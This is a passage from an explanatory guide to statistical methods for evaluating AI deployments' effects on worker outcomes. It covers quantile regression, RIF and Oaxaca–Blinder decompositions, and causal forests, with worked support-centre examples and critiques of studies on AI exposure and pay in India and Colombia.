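*Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression* (Alejo, Galvao and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a continuous variable, the unconditional effect at a given quantile is a weighted average of conditional effects. For each type of person, the conditional effect is taken at the percentile where the overall quantile falls within their own group. For example, the firm's median might be the 80th percentile among new staff and the 20th among experienced staff. The unconditional effect at the median would then combine the conditional effect at the 80th percentile for new staff with the one at the 20th for experienced staff, giving more weight to whichever group is more common around the median. Using the conditional effect at the 50th percentile would be a mistake, because it describes people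 in the middle of each group rather than people near the firm's median.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How would the distribution differ if everyone had access instead of no one? | Quantile treatment effects |
| How would the distribution for the whole workforce change if slightly more people had access? | Unconditional quantile regression |
| How does access change the spread among workers with the same recorded characteristics? | Conditional quantile regression |

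An evaluator who wants to estimate quantile treatment effects while using control variables needs a method designed for that purpose. Borgen and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first predicts who gets the treatment from the control variables, then runs a quantile regression of the outcome on only the part of treatment that the controls don't predict.

### Who gets access next

The coefficient predicts the effect of wider coverage only if the distribution of outcomes within each group, people with access and people without it, stays the same as coverage grows. This condition would hold if access were both assigned and extended at random and there were no spillovers, but real extensions are rarely random.

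If managers gave the assistant to their fastest workers first, part of the eight-point gap in the support team reflects speed those workers already had. Extending access would bring slower workers into the group with the assistant, so the median would rise by less than 0.05. Martinez-Iriarte and Sun (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary Treatment*, show that the direction of the error is hard to predict in general. The estimate can be too high at the 10th percentile and too low at the 11th, so an evaluator can't assume that selection makes it too high at every percentile.

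Random access in the past does not solve the problem if access is then extended selectively. Kaplan (2020) uses unions as an example in *Interpreting Unconditional Quantile Regression with Conditional Independence*. Even if union membership were as good as random among similar men, the regression would predict the effects of some policies and not others. It would predict the effect of a ban on unions, because a ban would apply to everybody. It might not predict the effect of a campaign telling workers that unions mostly benefit the low-skilled, because the workers who were persuaded would differ from the others in ways the data don't record. This matters because the method describes small changes, and small changes in coverage usually come from people deciding whether to join.

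Selection on recorded characteristics also matters. Suppose a quarter of the support team is new. Among new staff, access raises the share who exceed 10 tickets by 20 points, and among experienced staff it raises it by 4 points, which averages out at the original 8. The effect of ten more points of coverage then depends on who gets them:

- If they all go to new staff, the median rises by 0.1 × 0.20/0.16 = 0.125 tickets.
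- If they all go to experienced staff, it rises by 0.1 × 0.04/0.16 = 0.025 tickets.
- If they go to both in proportion to their numbers, it rises by 0.05 tickets, as the regression predicts.

Martinez-Iriarte and Sun identify this as a separate source of error, which can be severe even when unrecorded differences cause no error. An evaluator who knows the rollout plan can avoid it by doing the calculation for the people due to receive the AI next. For voluntary take-up, they offer an alternative estimator, which they apply to tuition subsidies and college enrolment. Like the formula for the effect of use, it requires a variable that affects outcomes only through take-up.

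### Thin tails, lumpy outcomes and single sites

An error in the density changes every coefficient at that quantile by the same proportion. If the estimated density in the support team were 0.128 instead of 0.16, the coefficient would be 0.625 instead of 0.5. Such errors are most likely in the sparse tails, where the result can depend heavily on how wide a range the kernel method uses. Firpo and colleagues note that the density is the part of the calculation that gains precision most slowly as the sample grows. It makes sense to try several widths and report whether the coefficient changes much.

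A poor density estimate can't reverse the sign of an effect, though. The coefficient is zero only when the gap in the numerator is zero, so an evaluator can test for an effect at a quantile without estimating the density. Sasaki, Ura and Zhang (2022), in *Unconditional quantile regression with high-dimensional data*, extend this test to a range of quantiles with a simultaneous confidence band, and their method also handles many control variables. They applied it to Job Corps, an American training programme, and found that longer participation would be especially effective for people with low potential wages.

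The formula requires the outcome to have a density at the quantile. It breaks down at a value that many people share, such as zero earnings. Software will still produce a number there, but it mostly reflects the kernel width. Threshold effects don't have this problem.

The usual regression formula for standard errors treats the quantile and the density as known, although both are estimates. Firpo and colleagues used the bootstrap, which can repeat all four steps on each new sample. The bootstrap doesn't help much when a system goes live at only one site. *From Coverage to Consequences* (2025) used RIF regression to study the removal of people from TennCare, Tennessee's public health insurance programme. Only one state had the policy, and the paper acknowledges that existing tools can't produce reliable standard errors for unconditional quantile estimates in that situation.

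### AI exposure and graduate pay in India

*The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) applies RIF regression to the pay of 45,757 salaried graduates in India's 2025 labour force survey. The explanatory variable is an index of how exposed each occupation is to AI, based on the abilities the work requires. The regressions compare graduates in the same district and control for age, sex and sector.

| Percentile of monthly earnings | Difference in log earnings per standard deviation of exposure |
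|---|---|
| 10th | 0.135 |
| 25th | 0.224 |
| 50th | 0.283 |
| 75th | 0.188 |
| 90th | 0.136 |

These coefficients describe the earnings distribution of salaried graduates as a whole, so they suit a question about overall inequality. Exposure is most strongly associated with pay in the middle of the distribution. If the association were causal, slightly more exposure for everybody would widen the gap between the 10th percentile and the median, narrow the gap between the median and the 90th, and leave the gap between the 10th and 90th almost unchanged. Mishra suggests that the link weakens at the top because high earners work both in exposed fields, such as software and finance, and in unexposed ones, such as medicine.

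But the association probably isn't the effect of AI. Software developers earned more than teachers before generative AI existed, so the index would be associated with higher pay even if no one in the survey had used AI. Mishra acknowledges that exposure is not the same as adoption, and mostly describes the results as associations.

The paper goes further and predicts that AI will widen the earnings gap between castes. Graduates from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes are 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations less exposed to AI than upper-caste graduates in the same district, so they would gain less if AI raised pay in exposed jobs. The concern is reasonable, but a regression on existing pay can't show whether AI will raise or lower pay in those jobs.

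### An inequality claim from Colombia

In *Augmented Human Capital*, Espinal Maya (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI augmentation is "inequality-increasing", based on survey data from 105,517 Colombian workers. Espinal Maya scores occupations by how much AI could assist the people in them, then tests whether a high score goes with more extra pay where AI adoption is higher. The paper calls this extra pay the augmentation premium. In quantile regressions, the premium is 0.014 at the 10th percentile and 0.269 at the 90th.

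The paper describes the method only as quantile regression and doesn't mention a RIF or any other step that would make the results unconditional. Its other wage regressions control for education and experience. If the quantile regressions do too, their 90th percentile refers to workers who earn a lot for their education and experience, many of whom may be far from the top of Colombia's wage distribution. The estimates would then suggest that pay is more unequal among workers with similar education and experience where the premium applies. Overall inequality could still move differently, as the union example shows.

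The adoption measure is a more basic problem. Espinal Maya had no data on which employers used AI, so the paper uses an index of average education, average income, the share of workers in formal jobs and the share in large firms. Income is therefore part of both the adoption measure and the outcome, and well-paid groups of workers count as high adopters whether or not they use AI. Some of the main estimates also differ between the text and the tables. For example, the premium among formal workers is 0.051 in one place and 0.164 in another.

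AI may well be increasing wage inequality in Colombia. Testing this would require records of actual AI use, a credible comparison between workers who use AI and workers who don't, and estimates for the whole wage distribution.

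## Decomposing a change in the distribution

In the year after a support centre gives its agents an AI assistant, some agents leave and new ones join, so the centre's results can change for two reasons. The composition effect is the part of the change due to a different mix of people, and the structure effect is the part due to different outcomes for the same kinds of people. A simple before-and-after comparison measures the sum of the two effects.

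In an invented centre, the share of agents who close more than 8 tickets an hour rises from 60% to 64%.

| | Share of staff before | Share of staff after | Above 8 tickets before | Above 8 tickets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Novices | 40% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 60% | 64% |

The overall share rose by four points, less than the rise in either group, because novices now make up more of the centre's staff. If the later staff had worked at the earlier rates, the share above 8 tickets would have been 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The composition effect is therefore 50 − 60 = −10 points, and the structure effect is 64 − 50 = +14 points. Novices make up 60% of the later staff and their rate rose by 20 points, so they account for 12 of the 14 points, and experts account for the other two.

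The 50% figure assumes that each group's rate doesn't depend on the mix. With fewer experts around to answer questions, novices might have done worse than 30% without the assistant.

### The Oaxaca–Blinder split

This arithmetic is a simple case of a method that the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973 to study pay gaps by sex and race. The analyst runs the same regression of the outcome on people's characteristics in each period. Let X̄₀ and X̄₁ be the average characteristics before and after, and β₀ and β₁ the regression coefficients. The change in the average outcome is then

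Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = (X̄₁ − X̄₀)β₀ + X̄₁(β₁ − β₀).

The first term is the composition effect and the second is the structure effect. Each term is a sum with one entry per characteristic, so the method also shows how much each characteristic contributed.

The share above 8 tickets is an average, so the formula applies to it. Before the rollout, being an expert raised the chance of exceeding 8 tickets by 50 percentage points. The expert share of staff fell by 0.2, so the composition effect is −0.2 × 50 = −10 points.

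Decomposing a change in a quantile takes one more step than decomposing a change in a share. Before the rollout, 40% of agents closed 8 tickets an hour or fewer, so 8 was the 40th percentile. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, point out that shares are easier to decompose than quantiles, so the analyst can decompose the change in the share first and then divide each part by the density, as in unconditional quantile regression. If the density at 8 is 0.10 per ticket, the 40th percentile rises by about 0.04/0.10 = 0.4 tickets an hour. Composition contributes −0.10/0.10 = −1.0 and structure contributes 0.14/0.10 = +1.4, of which 1.2 comes from novices.

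These are approximations because they assume that the density of agents is constant throughout the move. That assumption is safer for a move of 0.4 tickets than for one of 1.4.

### Reweighting, then RIF regressions

*Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2018) presents a two-step method that works for quantiles and other statistics and includes a measure of its approximation error.

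The first step reweights the earlier group to resemble the later one. In the support centre, each earlier expert counts as 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 of a person and each earlier novice as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With many characteristics, the analyst pools the two periods and fits a logistic regression that predicts which period a person comes from. If p(x) is the predicted probability that someone with characteristics x comes from the later period, and p is the later period's share of the pooled data, each earlier person's weight is

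w(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [(1 − p) / p].

Let ν₀ and ν₁ be the chosen statistic before and after, and ν_C its value in the reweighted earlier group. Then

composition effect = ν_C − ν₀

structure effect = ν₁ − ν_C.

These totals don't depend on a straight-line relationship between characteristics and outcomes, and Fortin and colleagues recommend reweighting even for averages. But the totals don't show which characteristics mattered.

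The second step finds that out by running a RIF regression, the method described in the previous section, in three samples: the earlier group, the reweighted earlier group and the later group. Call the coefficients γ₀, γ_C and γ₁, and let X̄_C be the average characteristics of the reweighted group. Each effect then splits into a part that the analyst can attribute to single characteristics and an error:

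composition effect = (X̄_C − X̄₀)γ₀ + X̄_C(γ_C − γ₀)

structure effect = X̄₁(γ₁ − γ_C) + (X̄₁ − X̄_C)γ_C.

The last term in the first line is the specification error. It arises because RIF regressions describe small changes, while a workforce may change a great deal. When Firpo and colleagues introduced the regressions, they noted that the method's accuracy for larger changes is an empirical question. In the support centre, the regression puts the composition effect on the 40th percentile at −1.0 tickets. If the reweighted group's 40th percentile were 7.2, the actual composition effect would be −0.8 and the specification error +0.2. When this error is large, the totals from the first step may still be reliable, but the contributions of single characteristics are doubtful.

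The last term in the second line is the reweighting error, which is large when the weights fail to make the earlier group resemble the later one. Adding terms to the logistic regression usually reduces this error, but with too many terms the model can predict the period almost perfectly for some people, who then get very large weights.

Bootstrapping both steps together gives standard errors. The R package ddecompose carries out the decomposition and computes the standard errors, according to RDocumentation.

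### American men's wages

Firpo and colleagues applied the method to the hourly wages of American men in 1988–90 and 2014–16, with about 250,000 observations in each period. The first two columns of the table show gaps between percentiles of log wages, where 0.01 is roughly 1%. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything.

| | Gap between 90th and 50th percentiles | Gap between 50th and 10th percentiles | Gini coefficient × 100 |
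|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | +0.201 | −0.075 | +6.60 |
| Composition, from characteristics | +0.052 | +0.038 | +1.97 |
| Specification error | +0.012 | −0.010 | +0.18 |
| Structure, from coefficients | +0.135 | −0.105 | +4.40 |
| Reweighting error | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.06 |

Inequality rose in the upper half of the distribution and fell in the lower half. Changes in the mix of workers pushed it up in both halves, so they can't explain the fall.

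Union membership shows how the detailed split works. In 1988–90, the RIF coefficient on membership was 0.146 at the 10th percentile, 0.343 at the median and −0.025 at the 90th. Its effect on the gap between the median and the 10th percentile was therefore 0.343 − 0.146 = 0.197. Union coverage fell by 9.5 percentage points, which contributed −0.095 × 0.197 = −0.019 to the change in that gap, about a quarter of its narrowing. The same calculation for the gap between the 90th percentile and the median gives +0.035.

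Without reweighting, changes in the pay attached to education appeared to widen the upper gap by only 0.007, which was not statistically significant. Reweighting raised the estimate to 0.045. RIF coefficients depend on the whole distribution of wages, so they can change when the mix of workers changes, even if employers pay each kind of worker as before. Comparing γ₁ with γ_C removes the effect of the changing mix.

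Firpo and colleagues are cautious about the bottom of the wage distribution because their model leaves out minimum wages, which matter there. An evaluator would have a similar problem if many agents did only enough work to meet a minimum target.

### The order of the split and the reference category

The support centre's composition effect of −10 uses the earlier success rates. Using the later rates instead gives −0.2 × (85 − 50) = −7 points, which leaves +11 for structure. Both are correct. The +14 is the improvement in results for the later staff mix, and the +11 is the improvement for the earlier mix, which had fewer of the novices who gained most. A third version keeps the −10 and the +11 and reports the remaining +3 as an interaction. The evaluator should choose one version before seeing the data and report the others as a check.

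Order can also matter when several characteristics change, because some methods switch them to their later values one at a time. Fortin and colleagues give the example of falling union membership, which would have a larger estimated effect if unions matter most in manufacturing and the calculation uses the earlier, more industrial economy. One remedy is to average over every possible order. RIF regressions avoid the problem by estimating all the coefficients together.

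The problem of choosing a reference category has no general solution. If a regression includes an indicator for experts, novices are the reference category and their 20-point gain goes into the constant. The indicator contributes 0.4 × (35 − 50) = −6 to the structure effect, because the gap between experts and novices narrowed from 50 points to 35. If experts are the reference category instead, the constant contributes +5 and the indicator for novices contributes 0.6 × 15 = +9. The total structure effect is +14 in both cases, but the contribution of "experience" is −6 with novices as the reference category and +9 with experts.

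Fortin and colleagues found the same problem in a decomposition of the American gender pay gap. Differences in how industries paid men and women contributed −0.092 to the gap in log wages with one reference industry and +0.014 with another. The problem affects only the detailed structure effect; industry's contribution to the composition effect was 0.017 with either reference. Fortin and colleagues advise choosing a reference category with a clear meaning. Some researchers use an average of all the categories instead, which Fortin and colleagues consider just as arbitrary and harder to interpret. When there are only a few groups, the evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting each group's share multiplied by its change, as in the 12 points for novices and 2 for experts.

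### When the structure effect is the AI's effect

Fortin and colleagues show that the structure effect can equal the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. In the support centre, that would be the assistant's effect on the later staff. As in other studies without random assignment, this requires that people with the same recorded characteristics be comparable across the two groups, and that every kind of person in the later group have a counterpart in the earlier one. Staff in a new job supervising the AI, for example, would have no counterpart.

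A comparison over time also requires that nothing else affecting results changed between the periods, which is hard to ensure. If the centre received easier tickets or a faster computer system, the +14 would include their effects. If a similar centre without the assistant had a structure effect of +5 over the same months, difference-in-differences would attribute 14 − 5 = 9 points to the assistant, provided the two centres would have changed by the same amount without it.

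If the AI also influences who works at the centre, the structure effect is only part of the AI's effect. For example, managers might hire more novices because the assistant makes them good enough for the job. The −10 would then also be due to the AI, and the overall change of +4 would be closer to the AI's full effect on the centre's results. If the experts had instead left because a competitor offered better pay, the −10 would not be due to the AI. The figures are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as hiring plans, exit interviews or staff turnover at a centre without the assistant.

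Quitting can also distort the structure effect. Suppose 40 of every 100 novices quit, all of whom closed 8 tickets or fewer. Of the 60 who stay, 30 close more than 8, so the novices' rate rises from 30% to 50% although nobody works any faster. Reweighting by experience can't detect this, because the leavers and stayers have the same recorded experience. Earlier ticket counts for each person would reveal it.

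A deployment can also change which group a worker belongs to. If an expert is anyone who has closed 10,000 tickets, an assistant that speeds up novices moves them into the expert group sooner. Grouping workers by their years of experience at the launch date would be safer.

### The Gini coefficient

To decompose the Gini coefficient, the analyst uses the same two steps with a different RIF. For a person with income y, it is

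RIF(y) = 2(y/μ)[F(y) − (1 + G)/2] + 1 − 2L(y),

where μ is average income, G is the Gini coefficient, F(y) is the share of people with income y or less, and L(y) is the share of all income that those people receive. The RIF is high for the poorest people and for the very richest, because adding either kind of person raises inequality. It is lowest at the percentile (1 + G)/2. The Gini coefficient for American men's wages was 0.33 in 1988–90, so extra workers at about the 67th percentile would have reduced it most.

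The RIF has no upper limit, which makes the Gini coefficient sensitive to errors in the highest incomes. This was a problem in the wage study because the survey recorded earnings only up to a cap, and the share of men at the cap rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. Firpo and colleagues used tax data to estimate the missing top wages.

They write that composition explains more than half of the rise in each overall measure of inequality, but by their figures it explains only 30% of the rise in the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient also doesn't show the fall in inequality in the lower half of the distribution, so it is best reported alongside the percentile gaps.

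### Decompositions of AI's effects

Few published studies decompose what an AI rollout did to the distribution of workers' results. The closest work asks other questions.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) decomposes a change in the average exposure of American job advertisements to generative AI, meaning how many of the advertised tasks the technology could speed up substantially. A language model judged this for 9.4 million advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The paper splits the change much as in the support centre example, but with a separate interaction term. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, a shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline in exposure. Changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5%, and the interaction accounted for the rest. Among senior jobs, the shift in hiring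 accounted for 71% of the decline.

These results describe what employers asked for, not how workers fared. They also don't isolate the effect of AI, because other things were affecting hiring as generative AI spread across the whole economy. But they suggest that both the mix of jobs and the content of each job can change within a few years. An evaluator who reweights by job title would miss changes in job content, so the structure effect would include the effect of people doing different work under the same title.

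The mix of workers can greatly affect a comparison between AI users and non-users. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a European study, found that workers who used generative AI reported more change in their tasks, but the association disappeared after adjusting for occupation and country. One explanation is that people whose jobs were already changing were more likely to take up AI.

Espinal Maya applied an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to the pay gap between formal and informal workers in Colombia and attributed 20.9% of the gap to AI adoption, more than to education. But the study's adoption index, described in the previous section, includes the share of workers in formal jobs. The decomposition therefore partly explains the gap by formality itself, which makes it weak evidence about AI.

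## Estimating effects by type of person with causal forests

Dividing a support centre's staff into experts and novices assumes that experience is the characteristic that matters. Evaluators often have data on dozens of characteristics and don't know which ones predict who gains from an AI system. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that estimates conditional average effects by searching these characteristics for types of people whom the system affects differently. It has safeguards against the false findings that such searches tend to produce.

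### Why trying many subgroups misleads

Suppose an AI assistant raises every claims handler's output by exactly two claims a week. An evaluator divides 2,000 handlers into 20 groups of 100, and half of each group has access. If weekly output has a standard deviation of 10 claims, each group's estimated effect has a standard error of 2. Chance will typically make the group with the largest estimate appear to gain nearly six claims a week and the group with the smallest appear to lose nearly two. An evaluator who reported only the group with the smallest estimate would wrongly report that the assistant reduced those handlers' output.

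The problem grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Twenty yes/no characteristics define 40 groups taken one at a time and another 760 taken in pairs.

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, note that clinical trials deal with this by naming their subgroups in advance. But a fixed list can miss a strong effect that nobody expected, and researchers who use one still have to adjust for the number of tests, as Imai (2026) points out in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*.

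### How the forest works

Wager and Athey's causal forest adapts the random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into small groups, called leaves, using a series of yes/no questions, such as whether they have more than three years' experience. An ordinary tree uses questions that separate people by their outcomes, while a causal tree uses questions that separate them by how much they gain from the assistant. If experienced staff produce more but the assistant helps everyone equally, a question about experience might be useful in an ordinary tree but useless in a causal tree.

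Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, improved the method and released free software for it. For a trial of the claims assistant, the steps are:

1. Predict each handler's output, and their probability of having access, from characteristics recorded before the deployment. Subtract these predictions from the actual values.
2. Draw a random part of the sample and split it into two halves.
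3. Grow a tree on one half. At each branch, compare the possible questions and use the one that best separates large effects from small ones.
4. Sort the other half into the leaves of that tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, often thousands.
6. To estimate the effect for one type of person, give everyone in the data a weight based on how often they share a leaf with that type. Then calculate a weighted effect.

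The predictions in step 1 come from models that did not use the handler's own data. If a handler's predicted output is 50 claims and the actual figure is 53, the forest uses the difference of +3, so stable differences between handlers don't obscure the effect. In a randomised trial, the evaluator already knows the probability of access. In other studies, this step adjusts for recorded characteristics that influenced who got the system. In *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, Athey and Wager (2019) simulated a treatment that had no effect but that some kinds of people were more likely to receive. When they ignored those differences in probability, the estimated average effect was 0.22, with a margin of error of 0.14. When they modelled them, the estimate was 0.13, with a margin of error of 0.15, which is consistent with zero.

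The score for a question in step 3 is

score = (share answering yes) × (share answering no) × (difference in effect)².

A question that splits handlers evenly into groups with effects of +5 and −1 scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 6² = 9. A question that separates a tenth of the handlers, whose effect is +11, from the rest, whose effect is +1, also scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. A small group's effect must therefore differ more from everyone else's to justify a branch.

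Researchers call the data split in step 2 honesty. Each question in a tree is chosen because the effects looked different in one half of the data, and part of that difference is usually luck. The other half played no part in the choice, so its estimates aren't biased by that luck. This leaves fewer people for estimating effects in each tree, but the split changes from tree to tree, so everyone's data are eventually used both to choose questions and to estimate effects.

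In step 6, the people who share a leaf with the chosen type divide a weight of 1 equally in each tree, and the forest averages these weights over all the trees. Let αᵢ be the weight of person i, Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ their output minus its prediction, and Wᵢ − êᵢ their access (1 or 0) minus its probability. The estimated effect is

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)(Wᵢ − êᵢ) / Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − êᵢ)².

A real forest would spread the weight over many people, but four are enough to show the calculation. Half the handlers have access, so Wᵢ − êᵢ is +0.5 or −0.5.

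| Handler | Weight | Access | Claims above or below prediction | Contribution to numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | Yes | +3 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | No | −2 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | Yes | +1 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.1 | No | +1 | −0.05 |

The numerator is 0.95 and the denominator is 0.25, so the estimated effect for this type of handler is 3.8 claims a week.

Older methods also compare people with their nearest neighbours, but they fix the definition of "near" in advance and work poorly when there are many characteristics. A forest learns the definition from the data. If effects change quickly with experience and not at all with age, the trees will mostly split on experience, and handlers with similar experience will count as neighbours even if their ages differ.

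Wager and Athey proved that in large samples the estimates centre on the true conditional effects and have valid confidence intervals. The proof assumes exchangeability and positivity, as is usual for such estimates, and that average outcomes change smoothly with the characteristics. The result is less reassuring for small trials. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that such methods may fail to detect real differences when there are many characteristics and few people.

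### Keeping teams and schools together

Athey and Wager also showed what happens when an evaluator ignores the groups people belong to. They used simulated data for 10,391 pupils in 76 American schools, modelled on a real trial. The treatment was a short programme meant to convince pupils that intelligence can grow.

Athey and Wager found almost no evidence of differences in effect when they tested a forest that treated pupils as unrelated, using schools it had not seen. The forest's predictions had reflected the fact that pupils in certain schools happened to do well, for reasons the recorded characteristics could not explain. Before this test, such a forest had seemed to detect clear differences in effect, and its predictions had nearly six times the variance of those from a forest that drew whole schools at a time.

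A firm with a few dozen teams could easily make the same mistake. It should keep each team together when drawing samples for the trees and when setting data aside for tests, even if it assigned access person by person.

### Testing whether the differences are real

An analyst cannot check a causal forest's predicted effect for each person, as they could an ordinary prediction, because nobody observes a person's true effect. The available tests instead compare predictions with average outcomes in groups. A forest will also predict a range of effects even if the system affects everyone equally, so the range alone is not evidence that effects differ between people.

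The calibration test is a regression on predictions from trees that did not use the person's own data:

Y − m̂ = a × τ̄(W − ê) + b × (τ̂(x) − τ̄)(W − ê) + error,

where τ̄ is the average predicted effect. If a is close to 1, the forest has the average effect about right. The coefficient b shows whether the differences between people are right. At b = 1 they are accurate on average, and at b = 0 they are unrelated to the real differences. At b = 0.5, people whose predicted effects are six claims apart differ by only about three claims on average.

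For the simulated schools, b was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.31, so the forest might not have detected any differences in effect. The half of pupils with higher predictions gained 0.053 more than the other half, with a margin of error of 0.071. Athey and Wager concluded that any differences were fairly weak, and they cautioned that no theory yet fully justified the test's p-value.

In a more intuitive test, the evaluator trains the forest on part of the data, predicts effects for everyone else, and sorts those people into groups from lowest to highest predicted effect. The measured effect in each group is the mean outcome with access minus the mean outcome without it.

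The table shows two possible results for 2,000 handlers whose data the forest has never used. Each fifth has 400 handlers, half of them with access, so each measured effect has a standard error of about one claim.

| Fifth of handlers | Average predicted effect | Measured effect, useful forest | Measured effect, forest that learned only noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predictions | −1.5 | −1.1 | +2.6 |
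| Second | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Third | +2.0 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Fourth | +3.4 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| Highest predictions | +5.5 | +5.2 | +1.0 |

With the useful forest, the measured effects rise with the predictions. The top fifth gains 6.3 more claims than the bottom fifth, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 9.1. With the noise forest, the measured effects are in no clear order and all lie close to the overall average of 2. The top fifth gains 1.6 fewer claims than the bottom fifth, with an interval from −4.4 to 1.2, which includes zero. Because the predictions are the same in both cases, we need the held-out data to tell the two forests apart.

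Even with the useful forest, we can't conclude that the assistant harms anyone, because the interval for the bottom fifth runs from about −3.1 to 0.9. Those handlers may gain nothing. It takes less data to show that effects differ than to show that the lowest one is negative.

Estimates from real trials can be less consistent. Imai applied a causal forest to a trial of an American programme that gave disadvantaged workers a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. The trial had only 722 participants, so when a third were held out for testing and sorted into fifths by predicted effect, each fifth had about 48 people. The fifth with the lowest predictions appeared to gain $3,400 a year in later earnings, while the second-highest fifth appeared to lose $1,910. When Imai rotated the training and test data so that everyone was held out once, the estimate for the lowest fifth changed to a loss of $3,720.

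The rotated data gave strong evidence that the five effects were not all equal. A separate test did not reject the hypothesis that the forest had ranked the groups correctly, even though the third fifth appeared to gain $5,320 and the fourth to lose $2,640. Passing that test is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is correct.

Evaluators should also choose the size of the groups in advance. Trying the worst-affected 5%, 10% and 20% and reporting the most striking result is another search through subgroups. Imai simulated the equivalent search for the people who benefit most, with 2,500 participants. Ordinary confidence limits held only about 72% of the time, while a band that allowed for the search held about 96% of the time.

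### Generic machine learning and simple summaries

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, built a full set of these tests that works with any prediction method, including neural networks. They treat the predicted effects only as a rough guide to the real ones, so the tests remain valid even if the predictions are poor. The evaluator reports three things:

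- how strongly real effects vary with predicted effects, as in the calibration test
- average effects in groups ranked by prediction, as in the table
- the average characteristics of the people who gain most and least.

Results from a single random split of the data can depend on chance, as the job programme shows. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis over many splits and take the medians of the results, adjusting for the extra uncertainty.

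Managers often most want to see the list of characteristics, but it only describes the groups. If the handlers who gain least have nine years' experience on average and those who gain most have two, experience may not be the reason, because the experienced handlers may get harder claims.

A best linear projection helps to separate characteristics that go together. It starts by giving each person a score, which adjusts the predicted effect using the person's actual outcome:

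score = τ̂(x) + [(W − ê) / (ê(1 − ê))] × [Y − m̂ − (W − ê)τ̂(x)].

Suppose a handler with access has a predicted effect of 3 claims and a predicted output of 40. The predicted output is an average over having and not having access, so adding half the effect gives a forecast of 41.5 with access. If the handler settles 46, the score is 3 + 2 × 4.5 = 12. One score is mostly noise, but the average score in a large group is a good estimate of the group's effect. The evaluator then regresses the scores on a few characteristics. A coefficient of −0.5 on years of experience would mean that, among handlers who are alike on the other characteristics, each extra year is associated with a gain half a claim smaller.

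Athey and Wager ran this kind of regression on the simulated schools. One question, set in advance, was whether the programme's effect depended on how many pupils already believed that intelligence is fixed. Schools where that belief was more common gained 0.117 less on average (95% interval 0.040 to 0.194), a difference that the general search had missed. But the evidence became borderline (p = 0.095) once the regression included other characteristics of the schools.

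Simple summaries like this also help the people who have to act on the results. Rehill and Biddle (2023) argue in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* that officials may make worse decisions with a complex model they can't interpret than with a traditional analysis.

### Averaging predictions over departments or countries

After training a forest, an organisation will usually want results for groups it cares about, such as departments, age bands or countries. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious method, averaging the predicted effects within each group, can give the wrong answer even in a randomised experiment. In the paper's simulation, these averages were wrong for causal forests and several other methods, although every model had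 access to the group labels.

Averaging a model's predicted effects over a small group can hide harm to that group. When effects are differences, such as extra claims per week, the true conditional effects do average out to the group's effect, but the estimates may not. Models fit the whole population and pull uncertain predictions towards the overall average, so errors that cancel across everyone may not cancel within a small group. If the assistant reduces output by three claims per week in a small department, the average prediction there could still be +1 because most of the firm gained.

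When effects are ratios, averaging them across people can give the wrong ratio for the group, even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose half of a group of customers goes from a 10% chance of booking to 20%, a ratio of 2, while the other half stays at 40%, a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 1.5, but the group's booking rate rose from 25% to 30%, a ratio of 1.2. Weighting each person's ratio by their starting chance of booking gives the correct figure.

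Persson and colleagues detect the problem by comparing the average prediction for each group with the effect that the experiment measured directly in that group. The difference is the estimated group bias, and the evaluator divides it by its standard error to test whether it could be due to chance. Subtracting the whole difference from the predictions can make matters worse in small groups, where the direct measurement is itself noisy. They recommend subtracting only a fraction of it,

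γ = b² / (b² + σ²),

where b is the bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. In the small department, the estimated bias is 1 − (−3) = 4 claims. With a standard error of 2, the fraction is 16/20 = 0.8, and the corrected average is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. With a standard error of 4, the fraction is 0.5 and the corrected average is −1.

They tested this on an experiment at the travel company Booking.com, with 18.5 million browsing sessions in each group. The company offered some users a free benefit if they booked a hotel, and an existing model (not a causal forest) predicted the effect for each user. Averaged by country, the predictions varied much less than the measured effects. Among the smallest countries, the bias ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured country effects. For the five largest countries, which supplied over three-quarters of the data, it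 was within one standard deviation. Subtracting the full bias increased the largest underestimate by nearly one standard deviation. The partial correction brought predictions closest to the effects measured in separate data.

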